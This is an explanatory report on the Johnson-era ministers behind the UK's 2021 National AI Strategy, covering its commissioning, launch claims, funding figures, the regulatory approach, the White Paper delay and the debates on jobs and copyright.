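# The Johnson-era ministers behind the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy

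## Who the ministers were and how the strategy was commissioned

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* is a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence whose stated goal is to make Britain "a global AI superpower". The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) published it on 22 September 2021, while Boris Johnson was prime minister. Six ministers in those departments were involved, though not all at the same time. Johnson reshuffled his government in the week before the launch, and three of the six took up their posts then. The other three had been in office while officials gathered evidence and drafted the text.

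### Two departments and one office

A secretary of state runs each of these departments and sits in the cabinet. Junior ministers under them each handle part of the department's business. DCMS, which handled digital policy and data, shared responsibility for AI with BEIS, which handled science, innovation and intellectual property. The government set up a joint team of officials, the Office for AI, to do the work. The team grew out of the AI Sector Deal, a £1 billion package from 2018. In a letter to the House of Lords, the science minister at BEIS, Amanda Solloway (2020), described the team's job as coordinating thinking on AI across government.

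AI was a small part of each junior minister's job. The UK government's *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Science, Research and Innovation)* page lists the Office for AI, "joint with DCMS", alongside research funding, fusion, space, life sciences and intellectual property. Its *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy* page, which covers the DCMS post as it stood from 2022, lists the same office alongside responsibilities that include online harms, gambling and lotteries.

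The AI Council, an expert committee with no statutory powers, provided outside advice. According to the UK government's *AI Council* page, both secretaries of state confirmed its members, who came from universities and from companies such as DeepMind, BT and Mastercard. Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the technology company CogX, chaired it. The council first met in September 2019 and last met in June 2023. Its minutes are the best public evidence of how the strategy was developed.

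The dates below come from the government's biographies of the ministers (*The Rt Hon Oliver Dowden CBE MP*, *The Rt Hon Nadine Dorries*, *The Rt Hon Chris Philp MP*, *The Rt Hon Kwasi Kwarteng* and *George Freeman MP*), except Solloway's, which come from the UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page.

| Minister | Post | In post | Part in the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Dowden | Secretary of State, DCMS | 13 February 2020 to 15 September 2021 | Announced it in March 2021 |
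| Nadine Dorries | Secretary of State, DCMS | 15 September 2021 to 6 September 2022 | Headed DCMS at the launch and during early delivery |
| Chris Philp | Junior minister for technology, DCMS | 17 September 2021 to 7 July 2022 | Gave the launch speech |
| Kwasi Kwarteng | Secretary of State, BEIS | 8 January 2021 to 6 September 2022 | Backed the announcement; still in post at the launch |
| Amanda Solloway | Junior minister for science, BEIS | 13 February 2020 to 16 September 2021 | Shared the Office for AI during the drafting |
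| George Freeman | Junior minister for science, BEIS | 17 September 2021 to 7 July 2022 | Shared the Office for AI from the launch onwards |

The UK government's *Amanda Solloway* biography lists her at BEIS until July 2022, which is almost certainly a mistake. Freeman had taken over her job by then, and the biography omits her ten months as a government whip, one of the ministers who organise their party's votes in Parliament.

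A seventh minister, Caroline Dinenage, was responsible for digital and technology policy at DCMS from February 2020 (DCMS, 2020), which made her Philp's predecessor on AI.

### The ministers on AI in 2020

Solloway's record on AI is thin. She and Dinenage both attended the AI Council meeting on 9 March 2020, less than a month after taking office. The minutes (AI Council, 2020) record that Solloway welcomed members and outlined "the priorities for BEIS and wider government", but do not specify them. The council's members wanted a strong government vision for AI, money to support it, and departments to work towards the same goals.

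In June 2020 Dowden announced 2,500 places on courses to retrain graduates in AI and data science, with 1,000 scholarships aimed at women, black students and disabled students. His argument was partly about safety. He said in the UK government's *2,500 new places on artificial intelligence and data science conversion courses* (2020) that a workforce that resembled the country would "help mitigate the risk of biased technologies being developed". Solloway, quoted in the same release, focused on the demand for skills, "from disease diagnosis to driverless vehicles".

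Solloway's fullest statement is her letter to the Lords of 14 August 2020, which answered a long list of questions from peers following up an earlier inquiry into AI. She signed it but explained that teams across government had supplied the material, so it is safer to read it as the government's position than as her own thinking. The letter states that "Responsible AI must be the framework within which the AI ecosystem operates", both to limit the risks and to gain the benefits. It argues that if engineers design systems for function and ignore ethics, people will not trust the systems and so will not use them. On that view, adoption depends on safety, and the two need not compete.

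Solloway also acknowledged in the letter that one idea had not worked as planned. In early 2019 the government paid for three pilots of "data trusts", in which several organisations let an independent body decide how to share their data. The lawyers on the project concluded that trust law was the wrong legal form and that a company or a set of contracts would work better. Solloway also cited a £33.7 million research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems and official guidance on AI ethics for the public sector. Peers had also asked about autonomous weapons. She replied that countries had not agreed on a definition and that the UK did not intend to change its own.

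Six weeks later the UK and the United States signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI research. It promised regular dialogue, shared research priorities, and protection against the use of AI "in the service of authoritarianism and repression". The UK government's *Declaration of the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2020) lists the UK signatories as the two secretaries of state, Dowden and Alok Sharma, who ran BEIS before Kwarteng. Solloway did not sign, though as science minister she might have been expected to.

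She spoke for the government in November 2020, when it gave £20 million to 15 AI researchers, including a Manchester professor trying to predict cancers before they fully form. In the UK government's *£20 million boost for world class AI research could transform cancer treatment*, she called it a duty to equip "the next generation of Alan Turings". Everything published under her name in 2020 concerned skills, research money or programmes already under way, and she seems to have made no public statement on the AI Council's roadmap or the strategy that followed from it.

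### The roadmap

The council had meanwhile been writing its own proposals. Sharma attended its meeting of 3 December 2020 and thanked members for the work. Goldstaub told the meeting that the proposals drew on more than 50 discussions with people in the field. The minutes of the AI Council (2020) describe the unpublished proposals as "already influencing Government policy making". This was the council's own assessment, but later events support it.

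The AI Council published its *AI Roadmap* in January 2021, the month in which Kwarteng replaced Sharma. The council mainly asked for a national AI strategy, with investment scaled up "for a decade and beyond". It based its case on competition from other countries. Germany had committed €3.1 billion to AI up to 2025 and France €1.5 billion up to 2022, while the United States was putting $1 billion into 12 new research institutes. The council argued that Britain started from a strong position and should "double down" on what had already worked. It also cited an estimate by the accountancy firm PwC that AI could raise UK GDP by 10% in 2030.

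The council made sixteen recommendations in four groups: research and innovation; skills and diversity; data, infrastructure and public trust; and adoption across the economy. It called for a ten-year programme of advanced training and secure long-term funding for the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI and data science. It also wanted everyone to have a basic grasp of AI and data, and the public to be able to scrutinise automated decisions. It asked for "strong but flexible legislation" and for regulators with the resources to do their job.

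The council called its roadmap a set of recommendations and "not a draft strategy", and accepted that the government could not do everything at once. Britain also could not compete equally in every sector. The strategy was meant to set priorities and a timetable, and the council left those decisions to ministers.

### Dowden's announcement

Ministers did not take up the request straight away. In December 2020 a House of Lords committee had published its own follow-up report on AI, *No Room for Complacency*. Dinenage's office issued the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 22 February. The response took the warning seriously and noted how closely it matched the roadmap. The law firm Slaughter and May was unimpressed and titled its commentary *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy*.

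Seventeen days later, on 11 March 2021, Dowden committed the government to publishing a national AI strategy. The decision may have been made in the interim, or he may have been saving the news for his own announcement; the public documents do not show which. The commitment was part of his ten "tech priorities" for the year, which techUK's *DCMS announces UK AI Strategy to be published* (2021) lists in full. They included broadband, data, online safety, start-ups, digital trade and net zero. The AI strategy came under the tenth, "unleashing the transformational power of tech and AI".

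The UK government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence* gave the strategy three aims:

- economic growth, by bringing AI into wide use
- responsible AI, which developers build in an ethical, safe and trustworthy way
- resilience to change, by way of skills, talent and research

In the release, Dowden said AI was a top priority for "the most pro-tech government ever", and that he expected it to create jobs, raise productivity, help with climate change and improve public services. His quote does not include the worry about bias that he had voiced nine months earlier. Kwarteng was similarly optimistic, speaking of faster diagnosis and smarter home heating. He said the strategy would help bring new technologies to market and cement the UK's status as "a global science superpower".

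In the release, the government promised to consider the council's recommendations, and Goldstaub said members were "thrilled" that it had taken up the main one. DCMS clearly led the announcement. The web page did not list Kwarteng as an associated minister until it was edited on 12 March.

The AI Council met on 11 March, the day of the announcement, and Dowden joined for the last item. According to the AI Council's *Minutes* (2021), he thanked members for their advice and told them that new figures showed a surge in the number of technology companies and hiring back at its pre-pandemic level. He said the sector, including AI, was leading the recovery. He then repeated the commitment to publish a strategy in 2021 and said the council would play a leading role in informing it. The three-bullet summary of his remarks does not mention risk or regulation, though he may have said more. Earlier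 that morning, before he arrived, an official from the Office for AI had taken members through the strategy's "emerging vision and priorities", so the drafting team was already at work by then.

### Kwarteng's Innovation Strategy

While that work went on, Kwarteng published a broader plan of his own. Kwarteng (2021), in *2021 Statement on the UK's Innovation Strategy*, told the House of Commons on 22 July that innovation was central to problems such as climate change and pandemics, and that Britain had to be in the vanguard. The UK government's *UK Innovation Strategy* undertook to identify seven "technology families" that would transform the economy. The University of Leeds' *Industrial strategy* page gives the list:

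- AI, digital and advanced computing
- robotics and smart machines
- electronics, photonics and quantum technology
- advanced materials and manufacturing
- engineering biology
- genomics and bioinformatics
- energy and environmental technology

AI therefore shared one of the seven places with the rest of computing. The choice still mattered because the government meant to concentrate its research effort on these fields, as Computer Weekly's *UK government publishes full Innovation Strategy* reported. It was then promising £22 billion a year for public research and development. Kwarteng gave the same reason as the AI Council for favouring particular technologies. He said that countries that "secure leadership in transformational technologies will lead the world" and that Britain had to keep up, according to Drives & Controls' *UK backs robots and smart machines in £22bn r&d plan*.

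### A nearly finished text changes hands

On 9 September 2021, six days before the reshuffle began, the AI Council met again. No minister attended, and the deputy head of the Office for AI presented the national strategy. The AI Council's *Minutes of the Previous Meeting* (2021) record that the strategy by then had a ten-year vision resting on three pillars. The first was investment in the skilled people, data, computing power, finance and customers that AI developers need. The second was the spread of AI to every sector and region, and the third was a "pro-innovation regulatory and governance framework that protects the public". Officials had also identified short, medium and long-term actions under each pillar.

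The roadmap's ideas are easy to recognise in this, but the tone on regulation is different. The council had asked for strong but flexible legislation, while the minutes' description of the third pillar uses the term "pro-innovation" and does not mention legislation.

Members still had to discuss matters including the timing, the overall narrative and the fit with the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. The wording may well have changed in the remaining 13 days, and incoming ministers could adjust the presentation, but it seems unlikely that they could have redesigned the plan. It is less certain how much of it their predecessors had designed. The minutes show officials and council members working on the strategy, but not which choices Dowden, Kwarteng or Solloway made personally.

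Attendees at the same meeting also heard that the Intellectual Property Office, the government body for patents and copyright, was preparing a consultation on AI that would cover the use of copyright material in machine learning. New ministers would soon take over this work.

The reshuffle took three days. On 15 September Dowden left DCMS to become minister without portfolio, and Dorries arrived from the health department. On 16 September Solloway moved to the whips' office. Times Higher Education's *New science minister awaited* noted that her successor, not yet named, would be the sixth new science minister in under four years. Freeman got the job on 17 September. He had been life sciences minister from 2014 to 2016 and had worked in the field for 15 years before entering Parliament. The science lobby group CaSE (2021) welcomed him as a "long-standing champion for R&D". Philp also moved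 to DCMS on 17 September, from the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice.

Of the six, only Kwarteng held the same post on 11 March, when Dowden announced the strategy, and on 22 September, when the government published it. Philp launched it in person five days after his appointment. He told his audience in *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit* that it was the first event he had spoken at in the role.

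## What the ministers said at the launch

The strategy that Philp launched on 22 September 2021 kept the three pillars that officials had shown the AI Council two weeks earlier: long-term investment, the spread of AI across the economy, and governance that encourages innovation and protects the public. The incoming ministers seem not to have changed them.

The strategy that the UK government laid before Parliament lists about 40 actions under its pillars. Most are reviews, pilots, consultations or publications. The actions include a national research programme, a study of the country's computing capacity, new visa routes and a White Paper on regulating AI.

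### The case for opportunity

Philp spoke to an industry audience during London Tech Week. He told them he had studied physics at Oxford and, at 21, had co-founded a distribution business that used software to predict how much stock to order. He took his main argument from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compares AI to electricity. Electricity changed almost every industry in the last century, including many with no obvious use for it at first, and computing later did the same. Philp expected AI to do so again, "in ways we cannot currently imagine". This is why the government wanted farms and energy companies, as well as technology firms, to adopt AI.

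He also said that the UK was third in AI, behind the United States and China, and added, "I know we can catch them up". He did not say when this would happen or how anyone would measure it.

Philp was more specific about public services in an interview after the launch for Raconteur's *Will the new national strategy make the UK an AI superpower*. He said AI could cut the time staff spend on basic tasks and let the government "deliver more for less". He also mentioned work at the Alan Turing Institute on storing power and feeding wind and solar energy into the grid.

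Kwarteng and Dorries each wrote a foreword, but the PDF runs the two together and prints both names at the end, so a reader could easily credit either minister with the other's words. The UK government's archived web version puts each name under its own text.

Kwarteng's statement was about business. He predicted that AI would have a "profound" effect on companies over the next ten years, and he wanted firms of every size and region to benefit as the country recovered from the pandemic. He expected the strategy to turn AI's potential into growth, prosperity and social benefits. He did not mention regulation or any risk from AI.

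Dorries started with AI in everyday life, including social media feeds, smart speakers, online banking, fraud detection and medical diagnosis. She warned that other countries were racing ahead with their own plans, and promised to build "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". The strategy's own goal is to have the "most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world". Dorries may only have been shortening this, but her version left out trust as an aim of regulation.

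Dorries's written statement to the Commons on the same day, DCMS's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), reuses much of the foreword. It omits the line about the regulatory environment and lists the three pillars, including the promise to protect the public. It also commits the Office for AI to publishing a plan for carrying out the strategy and monitoring its effects. Lord Parkinson, the arts minister, repeated the statement in the Lords on 11 October, and the DCMS text for that day names Dorries as the original author.

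Dorries told Parliament that the UK "leads the world" in AI research, its use in industry and its commercialisation, but Philp put the country third. The strategy's subtitle presents making Britain an AI superpower as a goal, although its executive summary describes the UK as one already.

### What "third in the world" measured

Philp's quote in the launch press release, the UK government's *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, refers to "the list of top countries for AI". There was no single list. The release itself ranks the UK third for venture capital invested in AI companies and cites a 2019 figure of almost £2.5 billion. In the strategy, the government ranked the UK third on three separate measures:

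- private investment in AI companies in 2020
- the number of AI companies
- citations of AI research papers per head of population

The investment ranking holds up, but it hides how far apart the countries were. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), from Stanford University, gives these figures for private investment in AI in 2020:

| Country | Private investment in AI, 2020 | Multiple of the UK figure |
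|---|---|---|
| United States | $23.6 billion | about 12 |
| China | $9.9 billion | about 5 |
| United Kingdom | $1.9 billion | 1 |

British investment would have had to grow twelvefold to match American investment, even if the American figure had stayed the same. The comparison with China supports Philp more, because the UK attracted more private investment per person. However, the AI Index also notes that China's central and local governments were spending heavily on AI research, which these figures leave out. Philp's other claim, that the UK was the clear leader in Europe, is much stronger, because the same report puts investment in the whole European Union at about $2.0 billion.

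Estimates of these sums vary. In the press release, Gerard Grech, who ran the start-up network Tech Nation, put UK venture investment in AI for 2020 at $3 billion, more than 50% higher than the Stanford figure. Even by his estimate, the gap with the United States would have been enormous.

A broader ranking, the Global AI Index from the news company Tortoise, also placed the UK third. In *On the new Tortoise Global AI Index*, Zicari (2021) interviewed the index's creator, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, five months before the launch. She said the UK "lags far behind in third place" and that its lead over the countries below it had narrowed. It had slipped on universities, supercomputing, research, patents and the diversity of its specialists. According to Raconteur, the index ranked the UK third for research quality and fourth for talent, but 11th for development and 19th for infrastructure. The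 overall rank therefore hid a weakness in computing, which the strategy's review of computing capacity did at least address.

The UK did not catch up in the years that followed. It later dropped to fourth in the same index, according to Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index*. In January 2025 a Labour technology secretary wrote in the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that Britain risked falling behind American and Chinese advances. That July, Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race by* (2025) still described the UK as "a distant third".

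### Where the £2.3 billion came from

Philp said in his speech that the government had invested £2.3 billion in AI "in the last seven years". That total covered spending since 2014 and included no new money for the strategy.

The UK government listed the main items in the strategy:

- £372 million that the state-owned British Business Bank had invested in AI companies
- £250 million for an AI laboratory in the National Health Service
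- £250 million for self-driving and connected vehicles
- £172 million for the Hartree National Centre for Digital Innovation, which works on high-performance computing
- up to £100 million for 1,000 PhD places over five years
- £46 million for research fellowships

Together these come to about £1.2 billion, roughly half the total. The list also includes items without a stated amount, such as support for the Alan Turing Institute. According to a footnote, the total excludes defence and some other government spending on AI. Some of the money was for programmes that still had years to run, so "invested" probably means "committed" in those cases.

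Paul Scully, a minister in the new science and technology department, put the same running total since 2014 at more than £2.5 billion in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Scully, 2023).

The University of Birmingham's *The National AI Strategy*, a comment on the launch, pointed out that the document announced no new investment and described it as "ambitious intentions, awaiting investment". It was still hopeful, because the chancellor had promised at the Conservative conference in October to add 2,000 master's scholarships in AI. In January 2022, nearly four months after the launch, an MP asked what the Office for AI's budget would be for the next financial year. Freeman (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that departments were still working out that budget and the funding for the strategy's programmes. He pointed instead to the autumn Spending Review, which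 raised public research funding across all subjects to £20 billion a year by 2024/25.

### Harm "where there is evidence it exists"

Philp said in his speech that the government would keep regulatory intervention to a minimum, generally use existing structures and adopt a "permissive mindset", while avoiding public harm "where there is evidence it exists".

Taken literally, this requires anyone who wants a new rule to prove that AI is already hurting people. The test works fairly well for a harm that builds up in many small cases. If a recruitment program rejects women unfairly, researchers can collect the decisions, demonstrate the pattern and ask a regulator to act, although some people suffer in the meantime.

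Relying on evidence works badly for a harm that has not happened yet. A new kind of system has no record to examine, and if the feared disaster is rare and very large, the first good evidence of the risk might be the disaster itself. By Philp's own account, people also cannot yet imagine how they will use AI, so they can hardly have evidence of what those uses will do.

Philp's statement can be read more generously. "Evidence" could include laboratory tests, near misses or experience with similar technologies, and his word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. The existing structures he wanted to use also include some regulators that act before harm occurs. The medicines regulator, for instance, does not wait for injuries before it looks at a medical device. But that protection depends on an AI system falling within some regulator's remit, and the strategy warns that issues could "fall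 between the gaps".

The government defended this approach in the strategy by arguing that many harms from AI are versions of older problems, that the technology changes too fast for one law to cover it, and that individual regulators can respond sooner than Parliament can agree on a new regime. These are decent arguments against a single AI law, but they do not show that regulators should wait for proof of harm.

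Philp also went further than the document he was launching. In it, the government acknowledged that some digital businesses were operating "without appropriate guardrails" and asked whether its approach was still right. It set out three options for the White Paper: remove some existing rules, keep relying on sector regulators, or add principles or rules for AI across all sectors. Officials had not yet chosen between them, but Philp leaned heavily towards the first two in his speech.

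### The passages on AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks that people can. A "non-aligned" AGI would have goals that conflict with what people want. The strategy covers the subject in two short passages, one near the beginning and one at the end of the governance chapter.

In the first, the UK government conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" and that since the 1950s researchers had been promising great advances in about 20 years' time. But it wrote that concern about the safety of such systems was not confined to the fringes of the field, citing *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Although it would focus first on systems that already existed, its "firm stance" was that it should take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer the technology in a peaceful direction that suits human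 interests.

In the second, blunter passage, the government wrote that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes that AGI would bring to Britain and the world. It mentioned this alongside existing threats, including deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian states and attacks on infrastructure.

Several actions follow from these passages:

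- Set up "horizon scanning", which means looking ahead for developments that could affect AI safety.
- Have the Office for AI coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, including whether officials have enough technical expertise.
- Monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly.
- Work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

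This was unusual material for a national economic plan in 2021, but the commitments were modest. They were about finding things out, with no budget and no new duty on companies. The horizon scanning was due within a year, while the work on catastrophic risks was in the last group of actions, for "the next 12 months and beyond".

They also follow a different principle from Philp's, because nobody can anticipate and prevent a catastrophe while waiting for evidence that it exists. The two principles could fit together if the government studied distant risks and regulated only proven ones, but it would then need a way to turn those studies into rules, which the strategy does not describe.

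None of the ministers' launch texts (Philp's speech, both forewords and Dorries's statement) mentions AGI. Philp listed many commitments, including computing lessons in schools and a pilot hub for technical standards, but left out the horizon scanning and the work on catastrophic risks. He mentioned safety only in connection with guidance for the public sector.

Kwarteng and Dorries put their names to a document that takes AGI seriously, and so accepted responsibility for it as government policy. That does not mean they wrote the passages on AGI, asked for them or had thought much about them. Dorries had been at DCMS for a week. APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022) records that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist on the AI Council, later told a parliamentary group that the Office for AI had developed the strategy from the council's roadmap and that the government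 had "accepted" it. Kwarteng had run BEIS since January and had more opportunity to shape the text, but nothing published at the launch links him to these passages.

The ministers' silence on AGI is also weak evidence, because a foreword is only a few paragraphs long and a minister at a trade event wants to encourage investors. AGI was probably not part of the message the ministers wanted to send, but the launch texts cannot show whether any of them privately worried about it.

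### Reactions

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in the government's press release that he welcomed the recognition of AI's potential and was excited to see how the strategy "translates into action". The chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, was more careful than the ministers, calling the UK a world leader in "certain aspects of AI". Computer Weekly's *UK government launches first national artificial intelligence strategy* reported that the Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers, called the plan a "crucial step" but wanted the Spending Review to match the government's rhetoric.

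The University of Birmingham comment called the strategy "community-driven" rather than political, since most of the earlier expert recommendations had survived intact. *Innovation and opportunity*, by Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, treated it mainly as a "signalling" document that set out a vision of innovation supported by a framework of trust. Dorries had similarly hoped in her foreword that the strategy would "signal to the world" what Britain intended.

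Peter van der Putten, an AI researcher at Leiden University who also worked for a software company, complained to Raconteur that the governance section was mostly analysis and discussion, with little about hard legislation or which authority would be accountable. The European Union and China had already made more concrete proposals.

The parliamentary group heard a wider range of views in March 2022. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, praised the strategy and said colleagues abroad envied it. He also argued that self-regulation "clearly isn't working in a number of areas". He objected to the EU's proposals because they targeted the technology, and he thought the law should focus on how people use it. Scott Steedman of the British Standards Institution was closer to Philp. He wanted as little regulation as possible, aimed at preventing harm to the public or the environment.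 In a survey that APPG AI ran before the meeting, 53% of respondents chose governance as the most important pillar, against 11% for investment and 4% for spreading AI's benefits. Respondents were probably self-selected, but their priorities differed from those ministers had stressed.

The sharpest criticism came from Prospect, a trade union whose members include scientists and technology workers. It told Computer Weekly that the strategy had "virtually nothing to say on privacy, rights or jobs". The privacy complaint is a little unfair, because the government said AI could undermine privacy and pointed to a separate consultation on data protection. The complaint about jobs is stronger, because the strategy treats them largely as a matter of skills and recruitment, while Prospect was worried about employers using AI to watch and manage their staff.

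Philp did not answer Prospect directly, but he did reply to a similar question from an MP, who had asked before the launch what assessment DCMS had made of how workers could share in the productivity gains from AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Philp, 2021), his written reply of 27 September, cited the ambition that "everyone can benefit", the retraining courses and future work with equalities groups, but did not mention any assessment.

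## Carrying out the strategy: jobs, regulation and copyright

On 20 October 2021, a month after the launch, Nick Fletcher, the Conservative backbench MP for Don Valley in South Yorkshire, asked what would happen to people whose work AI could do. He had secured a debate in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons. Freeman, five weeks into his job, answered for the government.

### Fletcher's four million jobs

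Fletcher argued that managers bring in AI to help their staff and later find that they can manage without those staff. He gave the example of buying coffee at McDonald's. For a while he had avoided the ordering screen and gone to the counter, to protect the staff. One day the counter was unstaffed, and a woman standing by the screen told him to use it. By the time he told the story, she had gone too.

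He then added up the workers he thought most exposed. More than 600,000 worked in call centres, fast food and driving, and over 3 million more were warehouse workers, shop assistants, postal workers and parking attendants. He put the total at nearly 4 million and expected most of these jobs to become redundant "in the coming years". He gave no source or date, so the figure is better read as a count of people in certain occupations than as a forecast.

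Freeman replied that computing had also caused "huge fears" of mass redundancy, but that Britain had instead become a software power with hundreds of thousands of new jobs. He was confident that AI would also create jobs if the government got regulation and skills right. The aim was "redeployment rather than unemployment" for people whom AI did displace.

Freeman's history is accurate but incomplete, because he counted only the jobs that computing had created. Hundreds of thousands of new jobs would not make up for the loss of most of 4 million. People avoided mass unemployment by moving into work that computers could not do, much of it outside the software industry. The analogy therefore holds only if AI also leaves enough work that it cannot do. Fletcher had argued that this time would be different because AI would reach "pretty much every job sector". Freeman did not answer that argument,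 although the strategy he was defending took seriously the possibility of AGI, which could do most of the work that people might move into.

He also conceded that his own Norfolk constituency was less than 40 miles from Cambridge but "feels 100 years away". Computing had created plenty of jobs in Cambridge, but few of them had gone to people an hour's drive away. This supports Fletcher, whose worry was largely about places like that.

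Redeployed workers also need somewhere to retrain. Freeman cited the conversion courses that Dowden had announced in 2020, the scholarships and PhD places, and more than 300 apprenticeships at a manufacturing research centre in Sheffield. The conversion courses offered one place for every 1,600 jobs on Fletcher's list, and only to graduates. The apprenticeships were more realistic for a redundant delivery driver, but there were very few. These schemes sensibly aimed to train specialists for the AI industry, but they did not amount to a plan for the people AI might put out of work.

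Freeman's other condition was public trust. He said the jobs would come "only if we bring the public with us", and he wanted Britain to use its freedom from EU law for a "race to the top" in regulation. He gave trust more weight than Dorries or Kwarteng had at the launch. But trust mainly makes people readier to adopt AI, and adoption displaces workers even when the technology is safe and well regulated, as when an ordering screen replaces the person at the counter.

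### The White Paper arrives a year late

The rules meant to earn this trust took longer than planned. In the strategy, the government had promised to publish a White Paper on regulating AI in early 2022. In March 2022 Philp told the AI UK conference, in his speech *International collaboration on AI and data governance*, that it would come "later this year".

Philp did report progress on assurance and standards. Assurance means checking an AI system and vouching for it, as an auditor does with a company's accounts. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had published a roadmap for developing AI assurance, which he thought could become a "multi-billion pound" industry. The Alan Turing Institute was to lead a pilot AI Standards Hub with the National Physical Laboratory and the British Standards Institution, to give Britain more influence over global technical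 standards.

Neither project placed a legal duty on anyone, which suited Philp's preference for minimum intervention but was also their weakness. Financial auditing is a large industry partly because the law requires many companies to have their accounts audited. Philp did not say who would pay to have an AI system checked if no law required it.

The White Paper was still far from ready. On 28 April, according to the minutes of the AI Council (2022), officials were asking members for their views on the scope of the framework. Members supported the general direction but warned that regulators' remits were likely to overlap. They also discussed a draft AI Action Plan, which seems to have been the monitoring plan that Dorries had promised Parliament at the launch, and suggested publishing the reasons for choosing its measures of success.

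Johnson's government then fell apart. Philp and Freeman both resigned on 7 July 2022, the day Johnson agreed to step down. Science|Business' *UK position on Horizon Europe up in the air as government implodes* (2022) reported that Freeman told the BBC nobody could negotiate international science agreements "with this chaos". Research Professional News' *Government confirms Kwarteng to have “temporary” responsibility for R&D* reported that around 50 government figures had left and that Kwarteng had temporarily taken on Freeman's responsibilities. The White Paper had missed its first due date months earlier, so the crisis cannot explain the whole delay.

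Dorries was still in office on 18 July, when her department published a policy paper on its "emerging" approach. In the accompanying statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *AI* (2022), the government promised "proportionate steps to address existing risks" and said it would be ready to deal with new ones as they appeared. The statement is close to Philp's position at the launch, with slightly more about the future, and does not mention AGI. The full White Paper was now due "later in the year", but the government missed that date too.

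Michelle Donelan, who ran the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, finally published it on 29 March 2023. Donelan (2023), in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, listed five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
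- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right

The strategy had left open whether to rely on sector regulators or to add rules across all sectors. Donelan combined the two approaches, but her cross-sector principles would have no legal force at first. She argued that AI was changing too quickly to fix the rules in law, and pointed to the sudden public interest in generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. The delay at least let the government take account of generative AI. A White Paper in early 2022 would have preceded ChatGPT and might have needed rewriting within a year.

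Her argument for flexibility is reasonable, but a principle without legal force cannot give a regulator powers that it lacks. It therefore does little to address the risk, raised in the strategy, that some uses of AI might fall between regulators. Donelan said the government would set up central teams to watch for such gaps and scan the horizon for new risks. Under the strategy, horizon scanning was meant to be in place within a year, and 18 months had passed. She also said the government could "intervene further if necessary". The law firm Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026, which listed the laws the government planned to pass, still included no AI legislation.

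### Dorries, Microsoft and algorithms

In March 2022 the news site Politico reported that Dorries had arrived at a meeting with Microsoft and immediately asked when the company was going to get rid of algorithms. An algorithm is any set of steps that a computer follows, so all of Microsoft's software depends on them. The story spread quickly, and it is still the remark on technology that many people remember her for.

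The sourcing is thin. Forrest (2022) reports in *Nadine Dorries says Silicon Valley bosses decide who gets ‘cancelled’* (The Independent) that Politico relied on an official who had been told about the meeting, so the account is second-hand at best. The London Economic adds that a lobbyist told Politico that Dorries had raised the same issue in another meeting. An official close to her suggested that the request had been "lost in translation", which is not quite a denial. All three sources were anonymous. Dorries probably did say something about algorithms that startled people, but the reported wording is not reliable enough to quote as hers.

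Her public comments at the time made more sense. She told ITV that "it's the algorithms that cause the harm" and that the Online Safety Bill would force platforms to show them to the regulator. She was talking about the systems that choose what people see on social media, many of which use AI. She wanted legal duties, fines and criminal liability for these systems, while her department was promising light regulation of AI in general. The two positions are compatible if regulation depends on evidence of harm, because ministers believed social media was already hurting children.

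### Kwarteng's power over takeovers

Kwarteng's strongest power over AI companies came from a separate law, the National Security and Investment Act, which took effect on 4 January 2022. The Act required anyone buying more than a quarter of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields to notify the government and wait for approval. AI was one of the fields, though only for certain uses, such as identifying or tracking people, advanced robotics and cyber security. As business secretary, Kwarteng could approve a deal, attach conditions or block it.

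The Act lets a minister stop a sale because of what the buyer might do with the technology, without proof that harm has already occurred. Freeman had raised this concern with Fletcher in October 2021, saying that AI could be a tool for industrial espionage and intellectual property theft and that he had already chaired meetings with other democracies about it. Ministers were therefore much more willing to act on a possible future harm from a hostile buyer than on one from the technology itself.

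### The plan to let AI companies copy

Copyright was where the government came closest to changing the law for AI developers. Training an AI system usually involves copying large quantities of text, images, music or code, and copying protected work requires the owner's permission unless the law makes an exception. Britain had introduced an exception for text and data mining in 2014, but as the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2022) explains, it covered only non-commercial research by people who already had lawful access to the material. A company that wanted to train a commercial product generally needed a licence.

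The Intellectual Property Office, for which Freeman was the responsible minister, consulted on widening the copyright exception for data mining between 29 October 2021 and 7 January 2022. It received 88 submissions. Rights holders wanted to keep the law as it was, while researchers and technology companies wanted more freedom to mine data.

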